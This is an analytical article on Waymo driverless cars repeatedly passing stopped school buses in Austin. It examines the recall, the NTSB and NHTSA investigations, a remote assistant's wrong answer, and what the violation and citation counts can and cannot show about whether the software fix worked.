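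Austin ISD's November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, according to Reuters' *US probes reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* (2025).

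These five violations are weaker evidence that the update failed than the letter suggests. November 5 was the first day of a 12-day rollout, so some of the cars may still have had the old software. A violation on December 1 is clearer evidence, because by then every affected car had the update. A district official told Fox Business that this incident showed the changes had not resolved the problem (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*).

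Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The remedy was the update Waymo had already installed, so no car had to return to a workshop. The recall report links 12 traffic citations, issued for incidents between September 25 and November 14, to the cause the engineers had found. At least seven of the district's 19 violations are not covered by those citations, perhaps because they did not lead to a citation or had a different cause.

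### Data collection with the district's buses

In December, the district helped Waymo collect data on its buses. According to School Transportation News, two Waymo cars and seven buses took part in a four-hour session. WIRED's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop* reports that the session was meant to gather information about the buses and their flashing lights, and that the violations continued into January.

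Such a session can supply useful training examples, but it is too small to show that a fix works. If each bus counts as one independent variation, recognizing all seven shows only that the car's failure rate is below about 35 percent. The recordings were also all made in one place on one day, which carries the same risk as filming every fallen rider on one test track.

Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, citing The Verge, reports that the district's count had reached at least 24 by late January. That was five more than on November 20, with about six weeks of school in between. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, the expected increase was nine. If the update had changed nothing, an increase of five or fewer would still happen by chance about 12 percent of the time, so these figures alone can't show that the update helped.

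### The remote assistant on January 12

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce safety rules, opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on January 12, in clear daylight on a dry road.

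A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

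The trade magazine School Bus Fleet headlined its story on the findings *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant answered "No" or what images the assistant saw. It also lists a January 14 incident involving a bus on a special-needs route but gives no cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

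The NTSB later began investigating another violation in Austin, on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

### Perception, decision-making and human input

The public record points to three possible causes, and each calls for a different repair:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
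| The software recognizes the bus's signals but decides to move off | The cause named in Waymo's recall report | Change how the software ranks its driving rules, or how it predicts other road users |
| The software doesn't recognize the signals, or is unsure about them | The question on January 12; the session to collect data on flashing lights | Train the perception system on more varied buses and lights |
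| A person gives the car wrong information | The answer on January 12 | Change what assistants see, how they are trained, or how much weight the car gives their answers |

The recall report describes only the first cause. Under Mobileye's classification, it would be a planning error, because the software misread another road user's intentions. Neither a perfect perception network nor a mathematical proof that the network always detects a stop arm would have prevented it.

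The January 12 incident is harder to classify. The car stopped before it asked for help, so its software had detected some reason to stop. Its question suggests that it was unsure whether the signals were active, which would be a perception problem. But Waymo may have programmed its cars to ask for confirmation in such situations even when they detect the signals correctly.

If the software did detect the stop arms, the assistant's wrong answer overrode a correct detection. If it didn't, perception failed and so did its backup, the assistant. The software's internal recordings could show which of these happened, but the preliminary report doesn't describe them.

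Perception may also have contributed in Atlanta. The car approached from the right, and the stop arm was on the left side of the bus, so the car probably couldn't see the arm at first. That doesn't explain why it kept going once it had driven around to the other side.

### Which kind of failure this was

The failure Waymo described in its recall report was reproducible. It recurred with different buses on different days, and engineers traced it to a software change. Because they knew the cause, they could also look for other scenes that would trigger it.

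The software's failure rate in a scenario depends heavily on how the scenario is defined. Suppose Waymo's cars encounter 300 stopped buses a week in Austin. The district's figure of 1.5 violations a week would then give a failure rate of 0.5 percent. If the software always moved the car when it classified the car as blocking a bus, the failure rate for that narrower scenario would be 100 percent, even though the cars handled most stopped buses correctly.

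Engineers who tested the old software on 300 ordinary stopped buses would have had about a 22 percent chance of seeing no failure. They would have learned much more from testing only scenes in which the car might seem to be in the way.

Several faults can cause a car to pass a stopped school bus. Waymo may have repaired the fault it found while another with a similar result remained, or the repair may have worked in only some of the scenes where the original fault appears. The district's count and the number of citations cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they record what the car did but not why.

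### What Waymo knew when it called the update sufficient

The recall report says Waymo released the update after "successful validation." It doesn't say how many scenes the company tested, how many were new, or what result would have counted as a failure. Six days passed between the committee's decision and the first installations, though engineers had begun developing the change earlier in October.

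When Waymo announced the recall on December 5, it said it believed the update had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). By then, its cars had driven with the completed update for less than three weeks, including the Thanksgiving holiday. The 12 citations linked to the defect had come at about 1.6 a week. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would have needed almost two weeks of school without a citation to show any improvement, and about 18 weeks to show a tenfold one. The December 1 violation had already interrupted the clean record.

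Road experience could not have shown so soon whether the update worked, so Waymo's evidence for it had to come from offline tests. Even thorough tests of the driving software alone would not have covered a wrong answer from a remote assistant. A test of the whole service would need to include the question the car sends, the pictures the assistant receives and the time the assistant has to reply.

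On December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo for much of the missing evidence. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and what tests the company had done, with their criteria and results. It also asks when the software or a remote assistant may decide that a car can proceed. NHTSA could use the number of encounters to compare failure rates before and after the update, and the software versions to tell which cars in the incidents had received it.

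### The federal review of the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will also look for the causes of these later incidents. NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy was inadequate.

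Most of the incidents in Austin's public count happened before the update, and Claims Journal gives only six for Atlanta's public schools, so the agency probably knows of others. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency's filing treats the total and the number Waymo reported as confidential.

Even if most incidents came after the update, that doesn't prove the rate stayed the same. If there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks of school before the update and 25 in the 35 weeks after it, most would have come afterward, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. People also look harder for violations once an inquiry is under way, which can raise the later count. The later incidents do show that the update did not eliminate the problem.

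Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations over school buses since March. If that record is complete, it is good evidence of progress. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the start of the query. At the earlier rate of 1.6 citations a week, Waymo would have received more than 30. Zero citations is consistent with a rate less than a tenth as high.

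But the statement covers citations, and a car can pass a bus without getting one. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman expects many violations to go uncounted where buses have no cameras, and criticizes Waymo for twice promising a fix. Austin's experience supports the concern about cameras, since drivers there had not noticed the violations. The months without citations also don't show that the November 2025 update worked, because Waymo's later changes may have solved the problem instead.

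### Why the overall safety figures don't answer the question

When it presented the recall, Waymo also claimed that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)). None of the incidents in the recall involved a collision, and Waymo says the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)).

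Like the figures for Waymo's whole service, this record is almost no help in judging a single fix. Passing a stopped bus doesn't affect the injury rate unless someone is hurt, so Waymo's cars could pass every stopped bus they met and still have an excellent injury record until a child stepped out and was hit. Encounters with stopped buses also account for only a tiny part of the miles over which the figures are averaged.

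A comparison with human drivers at stopped buses would be more relevant. Human drivers are a low standard here, as five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12. Waymo's Safety Board looked at rates of human violations before it decided on the recall, but the recall report includes no figures for either humans or Waymo's cars. Even a favorable comparison would not show whether the update had repaired the fault, because a car can pass stopped buses less often than people do and still fail repeatedly for a known reason.

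### Comparison with other Waymo recalls

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, was much simpler. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward, with the pickup angled across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. It installed a correction on its fleet between December 20 and January 12.

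As with the buses, the stated cause was a wrong prediction about another vehicle. The second crash happened to repeat the first almost exactly, with the same truck in the same position, so it quickly showed that the failure was not a fluke. But it gave no evidence of how the software would handle a different pickup at a different angle.

Waymo's recalls over school buses, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals don't involve towed vehicles. That is only weak evidence that the 2024 correction worked, because the cars seldom meet a pickup towed at such an angle. They encounter school buses every school day, often with a camera running, but a similarly incomplete fix for towed pickups could go unnoticed for years.

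Waymo was more cautious when its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways in 2026. It restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to Waymo (2026), and decided on a recall on June 8 while the remedy was still in development. With the school buses, it had kept its cars running during school hours while it installed and assessed the update. Unlike a software fix, a restriction protects people even if engineers have misunderstood the cause.

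In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In the hand-signal failure, as in the school bus failure, the car stops and then moves off too early. This is a reason to test for a shared cause, but different faults can produce the same behavior.
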